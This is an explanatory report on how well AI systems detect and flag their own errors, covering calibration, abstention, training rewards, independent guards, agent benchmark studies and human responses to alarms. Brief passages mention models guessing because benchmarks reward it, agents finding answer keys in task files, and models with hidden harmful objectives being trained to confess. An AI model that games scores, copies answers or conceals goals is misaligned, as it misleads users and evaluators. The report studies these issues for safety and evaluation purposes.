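The easiest way to get a warning from a language model is to ask how confident it is, as a percentage. This method can be used with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the model is right.

Developers can instead use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The probabilities were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its written reasoning and then repeated it. But they ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any of the other six methods in that test, with an AUROC of 0.72, so they could still help someone choose which answers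 to check.

Disagreement among repeated answers to the same question is another warning sign. In an example from OpenAI, researchers asked an open-source model three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any one of the dates could pass for a fact, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

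Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, puts a number on this disagreement. The system generates several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Grouping matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is zero. If eight agree and two give another answer, it is 0.72, and if there are five meanings with two answers each, it is 2.32. The three birthdays give 1.58.

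Kalai and colleagues tested a version of repeated sampling that takes less computing. Each of four leading models from late 2025 answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. On 4,326 short factual questions, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Repeated sampling cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, such as a popular misconception. Ten answers also take about ten times as much computing as one.

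Researchers can also look for signals inside the network. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity. By strengthening or weakening these patterns, they could make the model refuse questions about entities it recognised or invent facts about ones it didn't, which shows that the patterns help cause the refusals.

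Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A circuit that produces "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off (Naru News, *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?*, 2026). So the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When Anthropic's researchers activated the familiarity signal for Batkin, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

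The same mechanism can switch off a warning the user needed. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one he did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to block "I don't know", although the model could not recall a correct title. Suppressing the familiarity signal eventually made the model decline to answer.

A model can also be familiar with something and still be wrong about it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a small model that confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the model's entity-recognition features still worked, even though it had the tower's location wrong. Such features could help catch invented answers about obscure people, but not a false fact about a famous landmark.

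### Why tests reward guessing

A model may produce usable signs of uncertainty and still answer instead of abstaining, because its developers select and train models for high test scores. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

Guessing raises the expected score under such marking, even when the chance of being right is tiny. Naru News simulated two programs that each knew 3,000 of 10,000 birthdays. One abstained on the rest and scored 3,000. The other guessed and scored 3,023, so it ranked higher despite giving 6,977 wrong answers.

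Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating the marking scheme in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, 75% makes it cost 3, and 90% makes it cost 9. This is the referral rule from hospital screening in the form of an exam.

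When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring scheme in each question, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Better incentives in a test do not by themselves make a model good at judging whether it will be right.

Test scores give developers a reason to prefer a model that guesses, but they are only one influence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that developers also train models on the preferences of human raters, who often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. A new marking scheme for benchmarks wouldn't change those preferences. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when a test states one might still guess in an ordinary conversation.

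### Training models to report doubt

Developers can also put the incentive into training. Damani and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, then use the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. The danger is that a model could learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, because its confidence would then be perfect. But that earns zero, whereas an answer with a chance p of being right, and an honest q, earns p² on average. A better answer always pays more.

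Not every scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were logarithmic, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, and a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

On the kind of question used in training, calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with ordinary training. On six other tests, calibration error was 0.21 with this reward, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 before either. Rewarding correctness alone therefore made calibration worse on new tasks, as expected from the incentive argument, while the new reward improved it. But a typical error of about 20 percentage points is still large for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

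Other researchers train models to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, as giving +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in its basic form, 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 moves the threshold to 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that TruthRL's reported gains come from its own data and settings, and compares such training with less resource-intensive options such as better prompts or filtering answers afterwards.

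With a fixed penalty, the model learns only one level of caution. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to adjust to whatever threshold the user states. An earlier attempt using Kalai and colleagues' penalties produced a model that ignored the threshold. He and colleagues attribute this to a standard step in the training algorithm. The algorithm generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

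Suppose six answers in a group of eight are right and two are wrong. With a threshold of 50%, each wrong answer gets −1, which is 1.5 below the group's average. With a threshold of 90%, it gets −9, which is 7.5 below. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both differences into −1.73, so the model never learns that errors are worse at the higher threshold. He and colleagues dropped this division. They also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds to keep the largest penalties from destabilising training, without changing the confidence level above which answering has a positive expected reward.

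As the stated confidence threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. The user can make the model more cautious by raising the threshold, but can't take the threshold literally. A model that answered only when it had at least a 90% chance of being right would get at least 90% of its answers right, not 81%.

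R-Tuning is a simpler method. Developers first record which training questions the model gets right. They then train it on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" for the questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the labels reflect what this particular model knows, not how hard a question is in general. It suggests adapting the method to agents. Developers could record which kinds of task an agent completes and train it to express doubt about the others before it starts, which would come close to DARPA's original aim. But the record describes the model before the training, so it may become outdated as the model changes.

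A question can also be unanswerable because it leaves something out. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline such questions and then name the missing information or ask for it. A user can act more easily on a question like "Which year do you mean?" than on a low confidence figure.

*Spilling the Beans*, a 2026 conference paper, deals with errors the model has already made. Its method trains a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The habit carried over to a very different setting, where models with hidden harmful objectives admitted to them when questioned. This could help an investigator who suspects deception. It offers less protection against ordinary errors, because somebody has to ask and a model can't report a mistake it has no means of recognising.

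### Why a system's own judgement can fail with its output

A self-check is weakest on the errors that an AI system makes most confidently, because an error and a missed warning often have the same cause. If a model gives a wrong answer because its training data contained a false claim, the same claim will support that answer when the model checks it. Software that uses one camera image for both steering and checking will find the road clear if the image doesn't show a pedestrian.

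Bloomfield and Rushby want critical systems to rely instead on guards, separate components that monitor a system while it runs and step in when it breaks a safety rule. The strongest guards contain no AI, so engineers can analyse and test them by conventional methods. For example, an AI-controlled drone may have to stay within a block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back. The evidence that the drone will obey this rule then depends on the guard, even if the AI is unpredictable.

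The approach is harder to apply to a self-driving car. A guard can calculate whether a planned manoeuvre would hit any object on the car's internal map of its surroundings. But if AI perception software built the map and left out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian. A guard with its own simpler sensors doesn't rely on that map, but it detects less and reacts more crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections.

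Another possibility is a second AI perception system with different software or training data. If each system fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together on only one in 100 million. If all the failures instead come from hard scenes, which make up one input in 5,000, and each system fails on a random half of those, both fail together on one input in 20,000. Each system still fails once in 10,000 inputs, but joint failures are 5,000 times as common as the independent calculation suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems usually do better than single ones, but they object that nobody can feasibly prove independence to the level that such a calculation requires.

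They therefore recommend layered systems, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly tested one shuts it down if both fail. In a car, the main AI might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second AI system, which detects only that something unknown is ahead, changes lanes. The emergency brake is a backup that rarely has to act, which matters because frequent hard braking would be dangerous.

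A separate monitor can also be worse than the model itself at detecting likely mistakes. Damani and colleagues compared their model's stated confidence with the scores of separate models trained to judge another model's answers. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, while the separate judges had 0.58 and 0.60. One explanation they suggest is that a model can use the internal information that produced its answer, which an outside judge lacks. So a model's own judgement may be better at flagging answers it has some doubt about, while a separate monitor may be better at detecting mistakes the model doesn't doubt at all. But the monitor needs different information to do this, and a judge built from the same model and shown the same text may not have it.

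### Does a separate monitor count as self-diagnosis?

Whether a system detects its own failures, like whether it is reliable, depends on what counts as part of the system. When a car's emergency brake overrides its AI driver, the car has detected a failure but the AI driver hasn't. Passengers' safety depends on the whole car, so anyone assessing it should count the warning as the car's own. Anyone comparing AI drivers for use in other cars should not credit the driver with the warning, because those cars may have different brakes.

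The monitor does have to be part of what the supplier delivers, tests and maintains. A radiologist who notices a wrong verdict doesn't count, nor does an audit that finds one a year later. If they did, every system with an attentive supervisor would count as self-diagnosing, even reader A, which never flags anything.

Suppose a hospital connects A to another company's program, which flags doubtful scans. The combined system now has self-diagnosis, although A itself is unchanged. The hospital has also taken on a new responsibility, because an update to A could change the kinds of mistake A makes. The program's test results would then no longer apply, even though neither company had done anything wrong.

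For safety, it matters little whether the warning comes from the component that fails or from another one. An independent guard is often preferable when it can check a rule, such as an airspace boundary or a minimum distance on the road. No simple rule can detect a tumour in a scan or a wrong birthday in a chatbot's answer. A second source, such as another type of scan or a trusted database, can sometimes provide the check. Without one, the warning has to come from the system's own uncertainty.

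## How well do current AI systems recognise their own failures?

Current AI systems recognise some of their failures, but too few for users to rely on them to flag errors. Their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate than it was two years ago, but the evidence that they have become better at identifying their wrong answers is much weaker.

### Confidence stated after a task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA questions take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet or running a calculation. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The study used 165 of these questions. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An agent passes a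 GAIA question if its answer matches the stored one, and a τ-bench task if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, it was prompted to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the result was correct. The agent could review its whole record of the task, and the prompt included suggestions on what to consider, such as whether it had run into errors and whether the task was clear.

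Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary customers can't see a leading model's internal probabilities, and a separate judge would add cost and delay. Their results therefore show what a business can learn by asking the agent, but the models may contain better signals of failure than their answers reveal.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

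Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 illustrate the pattern. Their τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton's *GPT-5.5* and a similar page for GPT-5.2, all on the project's website. The GAIA scores come from Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* and were matched to each model using its average over the two tests. A lower calibration error is better, as is a higher AUROC, which measures discrimination.

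| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 |

On τ-bench, the newer models do better on all three measures. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 gets almost twice as many questions right as GPT-5.2 and is better calibrated, but its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The drop in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76 could be due to chance.

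The full GAIA table shows the same split between calibration and AUROC. The four most accurate of the 15 agents have an average calibration error of 0.17, against 0.46 for the four least accurate, but their average AUROC is lower, at 0.68 against 0.74. The most accurate agent, which scores 79.2%, has the lowest AUROC of all, at 0.57.

An agent's confidence is also slightly less informative on harder questions, which it is more likely to get wrong. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from those that take one or two steps to those that take six or more. Rabanser and colleagues found that both calibration and discrimination declined modestly as the questions got harder, though models differed a good deal.

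### Better calibration or just better accuracy?

Calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge. At the three models' accuracy levels on τ-bench, an agent that always reported 90% confidence would have calibration errors of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.11. The models' actual errors were 0.67, 0.27 and 0.11, so they could have got nearly the same results by reporting 90% every time as their accuracy rose.

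GPT-5.5 didn't report the same confidence on every task, since that would give an AUROC of 0.5 and it scored 0.72. But the fall in calibration error on τ-bench is not good evidence that models have learned to report lower confidence when they are likely to fail.

The GAIA results are more encouraging. If the three models had stated 90% confidence in every answer, their calibration errors would have been 0.77, 0.57 and 0.27. All three did better than that, GPT-5.2 by a wide margin. GPT-5.2 got only a third of the questions right, but its calibration error was 0.19, so its average stated confidence can't have been much above 52% and partly reflected how hard the test was for it.

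Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA, meaning that it succeeded more often than it predicted. Calibration error counts underconfidence the same as overconfidence, but an underconfident agent sends people correct work to review, while an overconfident one lets its mistakes through.

The τ-bench gain in discrimination is also based on few failures. GPT-5.5 failed about a fifth of its attempts, equivalent to roughly five of the 26 tasks. Repeating a task five times adds little information if the agent fails in the same way each time. If the repeats add none, a rough 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 includes 0.5, which would mean no discrimination.

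The paper's account of τ-bench is also inconsistent. The main text reports that discrimination has generally improved there, but an appendix caption describes most models' confidence as no better than chance for choosing which tasks to hand over, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as the only exceptions. GPT-5.5's score doesn't fit that description. The scores are a better guide than the caption, but there are too few tasks for either to settle the question.

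### When the test is wrong

Faulty answer keys can make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right, but the answer key marks 20 of those 90 as wrong. The agent then appears to have 70% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.20, when its true calibration error is zero. Faulty keys can also lower a system's AUROC by counting confident, correct answers as failures.

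When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, leaving 26 verified tasks out of 50, predictability improved more than any other dimension, mainly because calibration improved. An earlier version of the project's website gives figures for GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* lists a calibration error of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62 on all 50 tasks, and Princeton's page for the verified tasks lists 0.19 and 0.75.

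Errors in the answer key may not explain all of the improvement. Some of the 24 discarded tasks had ambiguous instructions, and an agent that confidently chose one reading was arguably overconfident. Still, the faulty tasks accounted for a large part of what had looked like poor self-knowledge, and other tests of AI agents may contain similar errors that nobody has found.

Princeton University researchers report a different kind of problem with GAIA: agents could find the correct answers in a file stored with the task, or on websites that hosted copies of the test. An agent that copied an answer would be right and have good reason to be confident, so its confidence would look more informative than it was. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version of the study.

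It also fixed a missing piece of software that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. That fault could have inflated the earlier discrimination scores, because an agent that can't open a file usually gets an error message. Recognising that kind of failure is closer to noticing that something is broken than to doubting an answer.

The final results have two other limits. Rabanser and colleagues ran each test with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another might have produced different results. The newest model they tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the study doesn't cover models released since then.

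### Warnings before or during the work

Confidence stated at the end of a task doesn't show that an agent could have warned anyone before acting. On τ-bench, for example, a refund has already gone through by the time the agent is asked whether it was correct. By then the agent also has evidence it lacked at the start, such as failed searches and the customer's replies. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the customer's reactions may be one reason discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where nobody responds.

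The programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues found overconfidence. It was better designed to test early warnings because it collected estimates before, during and after the work.

Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when they need it, which is closer to an early warning. Its tasks contain obstacles that an agent should notice as it explores, and the agent must resolve all of them to produce a correct solution. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 24% of the tasks when it had to decide for itself whether to ask, even with three attempts at each.

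Two other models in the test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5.1, resemble scan readers A and B. Each completed about 20% of the tasks, but on a separate score for asking the right questions, Gemini got 43% and GLM 30%. Gemini asked more often and resolved more blockers, but a task with one blocker left still counted as failed. GLM asked less often but made better use of the answers. A hospital or an airline with staff available to answer questions might prefer Gemini, a preference that the completion rates alone would not support.

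The question score measures self-recognition better than completion does, because an agent can ask the right question and then do the work badly. A model with a question score of 43% still often asks needlessly, fails to ask, or both.

### Declining to answer

Abstention is easier to test than stated confidence, because the model either answers or doesn't. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model therefore abstained on about half the questions, and o4-mini on about 1%. Wrong answers fell far more than right ones, which suggests that the newer model abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

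gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions. If it knew about as much as o4-mini and had chosen at random which questions to skip, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. Instead it got 22% right and 26% wrong. It gave up very few right answers to avoid a great many wrong ones, so its abstentions must have fallen mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The assumption that the two models know equally much is unproven, but it would have to be far off to overturn that conclusion.

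Even so, more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong. If right answers scored +1 and wrong answers −1, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero, beating both. It would also have beaten the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested with heavier penalties for wrong answers.

Unlike the questions in SimpleQA, many real questions have no answer, or none as the user has worded them. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions that included such questions. Some have no known answer, some leave out a necessary detail, and some rest on a false premise, as if a user asked when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize (she won two). Others are matters of taste or depend on information that has gone out of date.

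"AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train reasoning models most directly.

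By contrast, OpenAI's older *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may give a model a chance to notice that it doesn't know the answer.

The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. On SimpleQA, errors come from gaps in the model's memory, and a model that spends longer trying to recall a fact may detect that it has no reliable answer. Much of *AbstentionBench* consists of questions that are themselves flawed, for example because they leave out a necessary detail. A model trained on thousands of solvable problems has learned to treat every question as answerable, so it may fill in the missing detail itself and answer anyway. In one of its system cards (the reports that developers publish about their models),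 Anthropic also tests the two separately, with one set of honesty tests for factual questions and another for false premises.

Another difference is that *AbstentionBench* measured the effect of reasoning training, whereas OpenAI compared finished products that may differ in many other ways. The o1 models' higher abstention rate could have come from some other part of their training.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable overall, but on GAIA they were not significantly more predictable than other models. A buyer therefore can't infer from the label "reasoning model" that a system will stop when it is likely to fail.

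A model can fail to abstain even when it has detected that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested reasoning models on problems that have no solution and found that their internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, but that they still failed to refuse. If so, part of the problem is that models don't act on what they detect. This should be easier to fix than a failure of detection, since developers would only have to train the model to act on a signal it already has. Such training would not help with mistakes that leave no such signal.

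Models also give general warnings about their own reliability, which are much less useful. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model's output often includes the caveat that it can't introspect reliably. The caveat may well be true, but it applies equally to everything the model reports about itself, so it can't help anyone find the error, just as scan reader A's "95%" beside every verdict can't.

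### The study of 500 image models

The Stanford results published by CSET may explain why accuracy and self-recognition have not risen together. In the underlying paper, *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy when conditions change and resistance to images altered to fool the model, as well as ordinary accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images.

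The five scores were largely independent, and the few links between them seemed specific to particular sets of images. Corso and colleagues regard this as consistent with the hypothesis that training leaves large networks underspecified. A network has so many adjustable parts that a vast number of different settings would classify the training images equally well. Nothing in training favours a setting that also produces confidence that matches its accuracy or detects unusual images, so developers who want those properties have to train for them.

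Independence is not the same as a trade-off, so developers could in principle have both accuracy and good warnings if they worked on both.

The paper names three methods that raised the combined score: fine-tuning a large pre-trained model (the exception CSET singled out), adding training data, and using an ensemble. Ensembles have the most obvious connection with warnings because their member models can disagree.

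It is uncertain how far these findings carry over from image classifiers to language models. Language models are already trained with extensive pre-training and huge amounts of data, two of the three methods that helped image classifiers. Yet Kirichenko and colleagues found that making language models larger did little for abstention. Either more pre-training and data stop helping at that scale, or they never helped models notice that a question has no answer.

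### Is the gap closing?

The gap between accuracy and self-recognition is closing for calibration and for abstention on factual questions, but not for discrimination on open-ended tasks like those in GAIA. It may be closing on τ-bench, but the evidence is limited.

Users may be better off with a more accurate system even if its discrimination has stalled, because it makes fewer errors that could go unnoticed. Results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose each model's confidence is reduced to a simple flag that falls on 16% of its correct answers. Their AUROC scores of 0.80 and 0.76 would then mean that the flags catch 76% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers and 68% of GPT-5.5's.

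| In 1,000 GAIA questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 668 | 372 |
| Wrong answers with a flag | 508 | 253 |
| Silent failures | 160 | 119 |
| Share of wrong answers that are silent | 24% | 32% |

Wrong answers fall by 44%, but silent failures fall by only 26%. GPT-5.5 therefore has fewer silent failures, but any given mistake is more likely to come without a warning. The exact figures depend on the threshold for flagging an answer, and the difference in AUROC behind them is small. If the two models had the same AUROC, silent failures would fall by the same percentage as wrong answers.

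Models may also have become somewhat better at recognising their own failures even if their AUROC is flat. GPT-5.5 can answer many questions that GPT-5.2 failed, and some of those failures were probably obvious, such as a search that found nothing. The mistakes that remain are likely to be subtler, and a model that recognises subtle mistakes as well as its predecessor recognised crude ones has improved.

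To separate the two effects, researchers could give an old model and a new one the same finished tasks and ask each which had failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent only about its own work.

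## Do failure warnings help those who must act on them?

Good failure warnings help people catch errors, but too many false alarms can leave them worse off than no warnings would. Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late, or if everyone who could respond is busy with other warnings.

### Acting on warnings and trusting silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways people respond to a warning system. Compliance means acting when a warning comes, and reliance means getting on with other work as long as none comes. A radiologist who rereads every scan that reader B flags shows full compliance, and one who never looks at the other 900 shows full reliance. Reliance here describes the user's behaviour, not the system's reliability.

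Ideally, compliance and reliance would depend on different error rates. The radiologist's compliance with B's flags should depend on how often the flags are right, which is 40% of the time. Reliance on B when it raises no flag should depend on how often its unflagged verdicts are right, which is 98.9% of the time. Extra false alarms would then reduce only compliance, and extra misses would reduce only reliance.

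Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave like this. They had 32 students keep a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and the other three each had a different spoken alarm. One alarm was always right. Another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the students using them knew which kind of mistake to expect.

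| Alarm | Average time to respond to a failure | Same, when the alarm sounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Always right | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

As expected, students whose alarm often missed failures responded as fast as anyone when it did sound, but they controlled the ball less well than students with the perfect alarm because they had to keep watching the gauge.

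False alarms reduced compliance and reliance. Students whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect system, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also controlled the ball poorly while the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure. They were slower and less accurate at catching failures than students with no alarm, and they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. Students with the other imperfect alarm, which missed some failures, overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

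Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms do more to undermine trust in the whole system. The number of interruptions may also matter, because this alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. In an earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights. They found a similar pattern, in which frequent false alarms drew attention to the gauges and away from other tasks.

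Dixon and colleagues call the slower response the "cry wolf" effect. Hospital staff, who may hear monitors sound all day, call it alarm fatigue. People can also be too slow to learn that a warning is worthless. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer found that students running a simulated production plant only partly adjusted to the quality of their warnings and kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

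Dixon and colleagues tested only about eight students per group, and their gauge failed far more often than a good AI system would. False alarms are an even bigger problem when failures are rare.

### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose an AI system gets one output in 1,000 wrong, and a detector flags 99% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones.

| In 100,000 outputs | Wrong | Correct | Total |
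| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, or 9%, point to real errors. In general,

share of warnings that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of errors the detector flags, and f is the share of correct outputs it flags. Raising d from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because the result is still 9%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 50%. For nine flags in ten to be right, the detector could flag only about one correct output in 9,000.

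The flags are still useful. A flagged output is 90 times as likely to be wrong as an average one. A reviewer who checks every flag reads about 1% of the outputs and finds 99 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer always gets the answer right, checking a flag is worthwhile when missing an error is more than about 11 times as bad as doing a check.

Staying attentive is hard when a reviewer sees ten false alarms for every real error. If the reviewer starts dismissing half of the flags unread, about 50 errors get through. A detector with 99% diagnostic coverage then prevents no more harm than one with 50% coverage whose reviewer reads every flag.

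### Do confidence figures improve decisions?

Many systems show a figure beside each answer instead of raising an alarm. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested which figures help. They asked 272 people in the US to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and hours worked. After ten practice judgements, each participant made 40 more and learned after each one whether it was right. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the answers of an AI program that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

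| What participants saw | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI verdict | 78.0% |
| AI verdict only | 79.0% |
| Verdict and the program's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Verdict and the program's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Verdict, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw a figure specific to each case did significantly better than people working alone. They gained 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two more correct judgements out of 40. Anyone who always copied the program would have scored 80%, slightly better than the average for people who saw only its verdicts or its overall accuracy. People can't use overall accuracy, like the "95%" that reader A could print beside every scan, to work out which verdicts to doubt.

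*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later account by several of the same researchers, applies the results to physicians. It reports that stating the program's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while showing its performance on similar past cases did, which matches the original results. But it also says the similar-case figure was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", and the original results suggest the opposite.

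Behzad and colleagues chose the program's eight wrong verdicts so that four came with appropriately low figures and four with misleadingly high ones. Compared with seeing the verdict alone, a low confidence figure cut the odds that people followed a wrong verdict by 39%, and a low similar-case figure cut them by 45%. By the same comparison, a high confidence figure nearly tripled those odds, and a high similar-case figure nearly doubled them. The similar-case figure seemed to mislead people less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

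Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, where 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. The participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The advice was right half the time and was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence.

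Fregosi and colleagues describe the fitting labels as well calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination. The most accurate AI agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA had an AUROC, a measure of discrimination, of only 0.57, so its users would often see misleading confidence figures.

Neither experiment tested experts doing their own work. A physician may notice a wrong verdict that a layperson would miss. Unlike the participants in the income study, though, a physician would seldom learn right away whether a decision was correct.

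### Handing control back to a driver

A radiologist can spend several minutes on a doubtful scan, but a driver may have only seconds to respond to an alert. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 31 metres a second. Suppose a driver who has been looking at a phone needs six seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, and the car then needs 75 metres to stop. The alert must come at least 263 metres before the obstacle. For a driver who had been watching the road and needed only two seconds, 138 metres would be enough.

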